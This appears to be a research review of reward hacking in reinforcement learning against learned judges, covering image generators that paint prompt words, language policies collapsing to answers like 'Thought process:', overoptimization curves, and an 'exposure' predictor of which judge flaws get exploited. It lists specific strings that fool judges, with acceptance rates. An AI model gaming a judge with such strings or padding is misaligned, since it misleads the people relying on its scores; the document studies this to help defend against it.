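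No gradient passed through LLaVA or BERTScore, so the optimizer could not trace which pixels affected the score. It only made high-scoring pictures more likely. For this to teach a generator to write, some of its early pictures must have contained marks that LLaVA could interpret as words. The spelling in the published picture suggests that approximate spellings were enough. BERTScore gives a graded measure of similarity, so a slightly more legible word could earn a slightly higher reward.

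Black and colleagues attribute the failure to LLaVA's vulnerability to typographic attacks. The scoring rule may have contributed too. They used BERTScore's recall, which measures how much of the prompt appears in the description and doesn't penalize extra content. Even an accurate description, such as "eight turtles under the words 'six turtles'", would cover most of the prompt "six turtles", so the writing could still raise the score.

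The same kind of reward worked well on other prompts. When the team asked for animals riding bikes, playing chess or washing dishes, the pictures became much more faithful to the prompts, including some, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", that the original generator had never drawn successfully. Perhaps prompts with numbers were easier to exploit because drawing exactly six turtles is difficult and writing "six" is short. The turtles are a single published example, so it isn't clear how often the trained generator wrote the number instead of drawing the right number of objects. The team also trained without a KL penalty and instead picked the last saved version of each model whose images still looked good.

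### Openers that pass for answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a text counterpart when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge compared each answer with a reference solution and output YES or NO. A YES earned a reward of 1. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the policy's KL divergence from its starting point surged.

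The team then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94.26% of cases its entire answer was "Thought Process:". Another 3% of answers were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and nearly all the rest were variations on that sentence. The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

The run included a KL penalty, but its coefficient β was only 0.01. If the starting policy gave "Thought Process:" as its whole answer once in a million tries, a policy that always did so would have a KL divergence of log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. Before any rescaling of the rewards, the penalty would be about 0.14, far less than the reward for a YES.

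Zhao and colleagues then tested ten worthless answers, which they call master keys. Four are a blank space, a period, a comma and a colon. The other six are openers: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They tried each on five sets of questions, two on general subjects and three on mathematics, from grade-school arithmetic to competition problems. General-purpose judges had instructions to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

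The table gives the false-positive rates. The averages cover all ten answers and all five question sets.

| Judge | Average | Highest | Answer and questions with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, competition math |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | Blank space, competition math |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Thought process:", grade-school math; "Solution", competition math |
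| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", grade-school math |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", general subjects |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", high-school math |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, high-school math |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", competition math |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", grade-school math |

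Averaging results across master keys can hide a serious weakness. General-Verifier, a model built specifically to check answers, rejected most of the keys almost every time but accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of competition problems. High accuracy on normal answers can also hide a weakness. On 500 such answers, Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed closely with those of human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

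A list of forbidden phrases would not prevent this, because other phrases also work. The team searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to the known master keys. GPT-4o accepted one of them, "Let's do this step by step.", on half of the grade-school problems. Retraining a judge on examples of such openers brought its rates of accepting them close to zero.

### Why larger judges did worse

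Zhao and colleagues also compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest false-positive rate, but its verdicts on normal answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's. The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The two Llama models in the table differ much less, so the evidence that larger judges are worse comes mainly from one family.

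The team thinks a large model tends to solve the problem itself, find that its result agrees with the reference solution, and reply YES without properly checking the submitted answer. They had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. If they are right, hiding the question from the judge should help, and it usually did. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on grade-school math and from 78.7% to 2.8% on high-school math. On one of the general sets, however, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the problem can't be the whole explanation.

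In the study of math verifiers by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted lone symbols only 0.4% of the time, but here it accepted a colon on 86.6% of high-school math problems. The judge's instructions may also explain this difference. Hiding the question lowered the 86.6% rate to 6.8%. One of the verifier study's prompts also leaves out the question, and it tells the judge to reject nonsensical answers.

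Asking a judge to reason before deciding does not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues combined written reasoning with a majority vote over five verdicts, the average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### A newer judge

Some newer judges reject nearly all of these answers. Qwen3.8-27B accepted only two of the 14 worthless strings that Lyu and colleagues tried in their November 2026 audit. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of math problems and the word "True" on 0.4%.

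Better instructions do not fully explain the improvement. With the same prompt, which left out the question, the older Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems and a single opening brace on 69%. Another older model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accepted on 90% of problems a response that only claimed to be correct and promised unnamed theorems.

But newer models can still be fooled. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, usually accepted a lone brace but accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% of problems, so a test that used only openers would have made it look safe. The audit covers only known strings, and a policy may find others during training.

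### How far the parallel goes

In the clearest cases, both image scorers and text judges accept a word associated with the right content in place of the content itself. Images containing the word "pizza" often have captions about pizza, and the word "Solution" usually comes before a solution. On competition problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" 90.9% of the time and a blank space only 17.9% of the time, so the word itself mattered.

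Other judges don't fit this account. On high-school math, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of problems but "Thought process:" on only 23.8%, even though a blank space isn't a sign of a correct answer. In such cases, the judge is more plausibly comparing the reference with its own solution, a process with no obvious counterpart in CLIP.

The two exploits also differ in what the policy has to learn. An image generator has to learn to draw letters, and "sixx ttutttas" came from one that had only partly learned to. A language model already writes openers as the first line of ordinary solutions, so it only has to learn to stop there, which takes a single token that ends the answer. Stopping there still seems to be unusual, judging by how few worthless answers Lyu and colleagues found in samples from an ordinary small model.

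The text that fools an image judge also depends on the prompt. A generator asked for "six turtles" can copy those words into the picture, but it has to write something else when asked for four wolves. A language policy isn't given the reference solution, so it can't copy the correct answer. It needs an output that the judge accepts for any question, and "Thought process:" comes close. Success on any question then reinforces the same two words, which probably helps explain why nearly all of the collapsed policy's answers were identical.

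The difference in difficulty may not last, because it depends on how well the generator can render text. An image model that already spells correctly would have less to learn before it could exploit a judge like LLaVA.

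## Scores that rise while quality does not

Adversarial textures and painted words are obvious to anyone who looks at the output. When an ordinary-looking picture or a fluent answer scores higher without being any better, the problem is harder to notice. Detecting it requires comparing the judge's score with a gold score, such as human ratings.

### GLIDE and its human raters

In 2021, Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate judge, as ways to steer their image generator GLIDE toward a caption. Classifier-free guidance gave nearly the best trade-offs throughout on standard measures of realism and variety. But at the same level of realism, CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further.

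The team suspected that CLIP guidance was exploiting the metric rather than matching the captions better. Such an exploit would have had to work on two networks, because a CLIP model the team had trained on noisy images guided the generator, while a public CLIP model scored the results.

They turned to human raters to find out. Each rater saw two images and chose the one that looked more photorealistic, or the one that better matched the caption. If neither was clearly better, each method got half a win. The team first used such ratings to find the best guidance scale for each method, so CLIP guidance competed at the strength people liked most. They then collected 1,000 pairwise comparisons per question and converted the results into Elo scores, a rating scale borrowed from chess. If method A leads method B by D points, then

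P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Guidance | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 82.7 | 110.9 |
| CLIP guidance | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |

By this formula, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in about 71% of comparisons on photorealism and 62% on caption match. People therefore disagreed with CLIP score even on caption match, which it is supposed to measure. CLIP guidance still helped, though CLIP score exaggerated the improvement. It would beat unguided sampling in about 69% of comparisons on caption match, but only 52% on photorealism.

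We can't tell from the ratings why the CLIP scores were too high. Adversarial patterns are one possible explanation, but CLIP score may also give too little weight to things people like in a picture, such as rich detail. The Elo scores also don't show that quality falls as CLIP score rises, because they compare each method at a single strength. Showing that would require measuring quality repeatedly during optimization.

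### Finding the peak

Gao and colleagues could do this cheaply because their gold score came from a model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They set the starting policy's average score to zero.

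During optimization, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, leveled off and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b are positive, depend on the proxy, and differ between the two methods. A larger a makes the initial gain faster, and a larger b makes the decline start earlier.

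The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score equals a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score equals b·d. The gain falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

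For an illustration of best-of-n, take a = 1 and b = 0.2. These are made-up values, not measured ones.

| d | KL divergence | n, roughly | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 |

Here 150 samples give 96% of the largest possible gain, and the gold score is no higher at 22,000 samples than at 150. Losing the whole gain would take far more samples than anyone would draw. Reinforcement learning can move much further from its starting point. The policy that produced the garbled summary about the broken fridge had reached a divergence of 250.

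Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted up to n = 60,000. The coefficient b shrank smoothly as the proxy got larger, so larger reward models tolerated more optimization. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization against the same proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

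Why does the gold score fall at all? Random error in the proxy can't explain it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then the expected gold score of an output with proxy score s is

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 2 on the proxy has an average gold score of 1. A higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score, so this overestimate alone cannot explain a decline in the gold score. The team attributes the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better because this was true of every answer in its training data. Optimization then produces answers so long that the pattern no longer holds.

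### How far the preference data can take a policy

Anyone planning a training run would like to know the safe KL divergence in advance. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how it depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. In their model, the gold scores of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and allows a KL divergence of at most K. No policy can then gain more than

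σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The K term limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance, however good the judge is. The other term comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest. Even a perfect ranking of those relevant answers would only identify the best one, and the best of N normal draws is typically about σ√(2 log N) above average.

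Once the divergence K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons, a larger K no longer raises the ceiling and only gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would add only log 10, or about 2.3, to the safe divergence. In best-of-n, the divergence is roughly log n − 1, so n can grow about in proportion to M. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the possible gain only from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

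The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noise-free labels, the advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

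This is good evidence that extra preference data brings sharply diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence for the recommended divergence, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not its location. The experiments also covered only selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed policy. Training can move a policy toward answers that its starting version would almost never have produced, and the proxy's errors may be worse on those answers.

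### Where the extra score comes from

These curves measure the loss of quality without identifying what the policy does to earn the extra points. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a useful way to set out the problem, writing a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers whatever the judge rewards apart from quality, such as length, flattery or claims that the answer is correct. Unlike noise, it consistently favors the same features, so a policy can learn to produce them. Reward hacking is optimization that raises the bias term instead of true quality.

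Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) traced such biases in image generation in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, with four different rewards. In each run they tracked eight scores, most of which were not part of that run's reward. The four rewards were Human Preference Score v2 (HPS), a preference model; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects; ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to decide whether an image matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and the detector.

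| Reward | Other scores during training | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Aesthetic score rose; scores for correct objects and matching the prompt fell | Vivid, oversaturated colors |
| Grounding DINO | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores fell | Simple scenes with the object in the center |
| ORM | Preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores fell | Simple scenes with the object in the center |
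| HPS and Grounding DINO | Steadier, more moderate gains | Colors still oversaturated |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which the team used only for monitoring, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. The HPS run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

Under every reward, the generator also produced distorted images, including misshapen tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and in one case a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the judges could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt, in which people had marked one image as clean and the other as distorted. A judge earned a point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would give 50%. HPS scored 53%, the LAION aesthetic predictor 42%, and ImageReward, the best of the existing judges, 68%. Grounding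 DINO, an object detector that can still recognize a distorted racket as a racket, gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs.

Saturated colors and distorted rackets are different kinds of failure. HPS rewards vivid color, so training makes colors more vivid. Distortions can persist without raising the score, because if a judge can't detect them, training puts no pressure on the generator to remove them. They may also get worse as a side effect of other changes. The team's own distortion detector, ArtifactReward, showed no meaningful improvement under any of the four rewards. This is good evidence that the judges failed to discourage distortions, but not that the generator learned to distort objects for a higher score.

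The same study also used GPT-4o, another learned judge, to rate the trained models' images for realism. All four rewards raised the rating of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, which was 0.355 before training, and HPS raised it to 0.452. But HPS training lowered the realism rating of the stronger 7-billion-parameter version from 0.547 to 0.475, while raising its aesthetics rating from 0.553 to 0.653.

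### When a better generator outgrows its judge

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, propose a reason why a judge could help weak generators and harm strong ones. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and a short caption leaves out most of what a good picture contains. They approximate the score as

CLIP score ≈ I(image; text) / √(I(text) · I(image))

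where I(image; text) is the information that the picture and its caption share, and the terms below are the total information in each. Suppose the caption contains 4 units of information and the picture includes all of them. If the picture contains 9 units in total, the score is 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. If richer lighting and background raise its total to 16, the score falls to 0.50, although the picture matches the caption just as well. For a weak generator, learning to show what the caption asks for raises the score. Once it can do that, the easiest way to gain more may be to leave things out.

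The formula is a heuristic, but some evidence fits it. Ba and colleagues generated detailed images by expanding the original prompts, and ranked these above the images that people had preferred for the short prompts. CLIP scores matched that ranking only 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When they optimized a strong generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, for CLIP score, the average aesthetic score of its images fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and a measure of visual detail based on JPEG compression fell from 313 to 280. They describe this run as a crash, so a bias toward plain images may not be the only cause of these drops.

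Training on human choices reduces the problem. PickScore, which is also built on CLIP, agreed with the ranking 75.4% of the time. But the ranking is partly based on the assumption that more detailed prompts make better pictures, so these figures don't directly measure agreement with people.

Narrower judges measure even less of an image's quality. *GARDO* (2025) describes training an image generator on a reward for legible text, which a program reads from the finished picture. The standard method, Flow-GRPO, raised this score but made the images worse. The reward depended only on the lettering, so the rest of the picture could deteriorate without reducing the score.

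### Drifting styles and lost variety

Longer training can shift the overall style of a generator's images. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion model, instead of CLIP's image encoder. They then optimized the same generator against this reward model and kept PickScore as an independent check. Both scores rose at first. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, while the reward leveled off or fluctuated.

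By step 780 the generator had started sometimes adding people to scenes whose prompts didn't mention any, and it drifted toward an anime style unless the prompt asked for realism. Liu and colleagues noticed that their reward model tended to score images with people more highly, which would explain the added people. Each picture might look fine on its own, so a reviewer who checks single images could easily miss a pattern that becomes clear only across many prompts. Using a different kind of network to judge the images had evidently not removed the problem.

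Style drift often comes with a loss of variety. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) show generators that produce much the same face, style, layout and tone for varied prompts. They call this preference mode collapse.

A judge that scores one image at a time gives no credit for variety, so even an accurate judge can let scores rise while quality does not. Suppose a generator draws portraits and landscapes equally often, and the judge gives portraits 7.0 and landscapes 6.9. Drawing only portraits maximizes the average score. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy still draws some landscapes, but it multiplies the odds of a portrait by e^(0.1/β). Those odds are about 1.1 to 1 with β = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 with β = 0.01. People might agree that the portraits are slightly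 better and still dislike a generator that draws almost nothing else.

High scores are possible without collapse, however. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared several training methods that were allowed a limited number of queries to the LAION aesthetic predictor. They used ImageReward to measure how well images matched their prompts, and measured variety as the average difference between pairs of images. One existing method, SEIKO-Bootstrap, reached an aesthetic score of 7.80, but its ImageReward score was −1.69 and its variety was 0.24. A version of their own method, SQDF, reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 with an ImageReward score of 1.14 and a variety of 0.53.

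Both methods penalized KL divergence and ended with nearly the same proxy score, but their images were very different by the other measures. A high proxy score alone is thus poor evidence either that a generator has improved or that it has collapsed.

### Longer, tidier and more agreeable answers

Language judges have biases similar to image scorers' preference for saturated color. The best known is a preference for long answers, but judges may also favor headings and bullet points, vague generalities, or agreement with the user. Good answers can have these features too, since a thorough explanation tends to be long and a well-organized one may need headings, but the features are easy to add without improving anything else.

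This preference is a bias only if people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests this by adding one such trait at a time to answers, then comparing how often judges and people choose the altered version. Reward models came closest to people on structured formatting, where their preference rates were still off by about 15%. Model-graded evaluators differed most from people on length and vagueness. Reward models favored agreeable answers about as strongly as people did, while model-graded evaluators favored them more.

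*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a larger formatting bias in a small test. Two annotators and five language models compared 30 pairs of answers. Each pair had one version in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullets and bold text. The people chose Markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts, and four of the five models chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. With so few verdicts, the human figure is uncertain by several points, but that is too little to explain a gap of 40.

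Ordinary accuracy tests can hide such biases, because in most pairs the longer answer may be the better one. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a more revealing set of pairs, drawn from 140,000 human preferences between chatbot answers. In every pair, people preferred the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A judge that always chose the longer answer would get every pair wrong. But a good result on this set means little unless the judge also does well on ordinary pairs, because a judge could get every pair right by always choosing the shorter answer.

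### Rubrics that reward saying more

Grading against a rubric can still reward length, even when no criterion mentions it, because most criteria are met by including something, and a longer answer has more chances to include it. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, nine for including particular facts and one for avoiding irrelevant material. An answer that adds a page of loosely related claims may happen to include three more of the facts. Those facts add 0.3 to its reward, while the irrelevant material subtracts at most 0.1.

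Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern in training with strong graders, where mistakes in applying the rubric were less of a problem. A model comparing answers with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answer to the original policy's on 85.8% of prompts, but models comparing them without the rubric preferred the original policy's on 78.4%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports these figures and explains how the pattern arose. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. The trained policy met 42.5% of these, up from 27.6%, but did worse on criteria that require something to be absent. Its answers were longer and contained more claims. A standard line about consulting a doctor also easily satisfied some safety criteria.

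Even in the most favorable strong-grader run, on science questions, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original policy when no rubric was used. Language models judged these comparisons, and they tend to favor long answers. Here they favored the original policy's shorter ones, which makes the result more credible than if it had matched their usual bias.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that length did not explain a similar failure, in which training made answers four times as long and a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Cutting the trained answers by 42% did not make them any more appropriate. A judge from another family of models gave the same ranking, so the result was not peculiar to one judge. The rubric data was not the cause either, since fine-tuning on the same data without reinforcement learning produced a model that did better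 than the untrained one.

Changing how the reward combined the verdicts on separate criteria, without changing the wording of the criteria, did alter the collapse in medicine and dialogue, and partly in science. Length is then more a symptom than a cause. A weighted sum rewards each additional item whether or not it improves the answer as a whole, so a policy that collects as many items as possible will write long answers. The object detector in the image experiments had a similar effect in the opposite direction. It rewarded only recognizable objects, and the generator produced simple scenes.

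The rubric score alone would not have revealed any of this, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal that depends on neither the training judge nor the rubrics. If that signal shares the training judge's biases, the gap will understate the reward hacking.

### When people share the bias

Human ratings have some of these biases too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that people choose longer answers disproportionately often in preference datasets, and that annotators systematically reward flattery and agreement. A reward model trained on those choices may reproduce them accurately. If optimization then makes a policy more flattering, the proxy score and the human ratings can both rise while the answers become less useful.

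Removing the preference for length can also do harm, because people sometimes have good reason to want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two methods of weakening the link between reward and length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favored the longer response. Correcting one bias may also redirect optimization toward another, such as a bias for formatting or flattery, if the judge still rewards those.

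Gao and colleagues' formulas for overoptimization describe the gap between a proxy and the model that supplied its labels. The formulas don't cover the gap that can also exist between labels and what people want, which the paper notes. Its example is a robotic hand trained on human feedback, which learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same viewers would have made the reward model better at predicting their approval, but would not have taught the hand to grasp the ball.

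## Which flaws an optimizer finds

An audit can show that a judge accepts a lone brace or "Thought process:" as a correct answer, yet training may never exploit either flaw. Huang and colleagues found that training exploited their fine-tuned math verifier but not the off-the-shelf one, although that one was also flawed. An audit examines the judge without the policy, but reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it, and how strongly it does so depends on how the policy's other answers scored.

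### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

Most of the relevant experiments on language models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and reinforces answers that beat the estimate. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and gives answer i the advantage

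Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the answer gets this number. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a judge gives each of eight answers a reward of 1 or 0 and accepts a share q of them. The mean reward is q, and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

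(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

| Accepted answers out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer | Accepted answer, without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 | 0.25 |

In a group of eight answers, an exploit is reinforced 4.6 times as strongly when it is the only accepted answer as when five others are also accepted. If all eight get the same verdict, the group provides no training signal.

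Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to prompts on which nearly every answer passes or nearly every answer fails. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose answers all agree. Bay and Yearick (2026) treat all three algorithms as different settings of one parameter in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Omitting the division would still leave extra weight on a lone success because, as the last column shows, it only reduces the ratio from 4.6 to 3.5.

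### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues proposed that a policy will first exploit the flaw that earns the most rewards at the start of training. They call this quantity exposure:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is how often the starting policy produces a given kind of bad answer, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. The product of these two rates and the number of answers per training step, here 256, is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

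They could not test this on an untouched policy because their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely wrote any of the 14 kinds of worthless answer. Even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. The team therefore fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with worthless strings so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three starting policies this way and rotated the percentages so that every pattern appeared once at each. This varied a pattern's propensity across policies while keeping a given judge's false-positive rate for it the same.

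Before training, the team measured each judge's false-positive rates on 471 problems and each policy's propensities on 4,000 sampled answers per difficulty level. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. The 36 main runs comprised:

- 24 runs that paired four judges with each of the three policies, on both easy and hard problems
- 9 runs on hard problems with three further judges, to see whether the pattern held
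- 3 control runs on hard problems, with no planted flaws

A pattern counted as exploited once two consecutive checks showed a rise of at least five percentage points in the share of test answers that used the pattern, were wrong, and still passed the judge.

Twelve runs ended in exploitation. In all 12, the first pattern to take off was the one with the highest exposure.

| Predictor | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | Score for separating exploited from unexploited patterns |
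|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Not applicable | 0.379 |

The last column covers the first 24 runs and gives the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing would score 0.5. The false-positive rate scores nearly as well as exposure. A developer could therefore learn much about which flaws are dangerous from the judge alone, but would also need to sample the policy to predict which flaw will be exploited first. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

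An obvious flaw can therefore be harmless for a while. The team correctly predicted that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would survive training against the policy with the lowest dose of braces, even though it usually accepted a lone brace.

Exposure also explains Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Their audit averaged over many symbols, which made the two verifiers look similar. For the brace alone, Lyu and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 63% for the fine-tuned verifier and 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs. They exploited the original in one run, the only one in which its highest exposure was comparable to the fine-tuned verifier's.

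### Thresholds, timing and takeovers

In the main runs, the lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred was 1.92 rewarded responses per step. This threshold had some predictive value. Set using the first four judges, it correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other judges.

The threshold probably depends on the length of the run. Patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they took off, and the timing of the first exploit fitted

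step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

A pattern with an exposure of 4 should take off around step 68, and one with an exposure of 2 around step 138. A pattern with an exposure of 1 should need about 280 of the 300 available steps. In a run of several thousand steps, much rarer flaws might have time to grow.

Planting 14 flaws had taken up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so the team also ran a smaller test with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

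| Judge | Planted answer | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claims "advanced algorithms" show the answer is correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claims unnamed theorems prove it | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
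| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claims unnamed theorems prove it | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | A fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | None |

"Thought process:" began to spread from an exposure well below 1.92 because the brace had changed the average reward it had to beat. Once braces fill most of a group, the average reward approaches their acceptance rate of 69%. The judge accepts "Thought process:" 86% of the time, so it then beats the average, and it had replaced the brace by the end of the run. Exposure at the start predicts only the first exploit. After that, the flaw the judge accepts most often has the advantage, provided the policy still produces it.

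Blocking the leading exploit delays exploitation only briefly. In two runs, the team repeated the training with a rule rejecting the pattern that had won before. Another pattern took off in each run, only 10 steps later than the original in one and 20 in the other. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in one of these runs.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The policy initially solved about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. Of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, seven showed exploitation only on the hard problems, and none showed it only on the easy problems. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 but did not lead to exploitation.

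The advantage formula suggests why. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of all answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit on a hard problem therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage. Rejections matter too. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability F and the group's average acceptance is q, the expected advantage of each attempt is proportional to

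(F − q) / √(q(1 − q))

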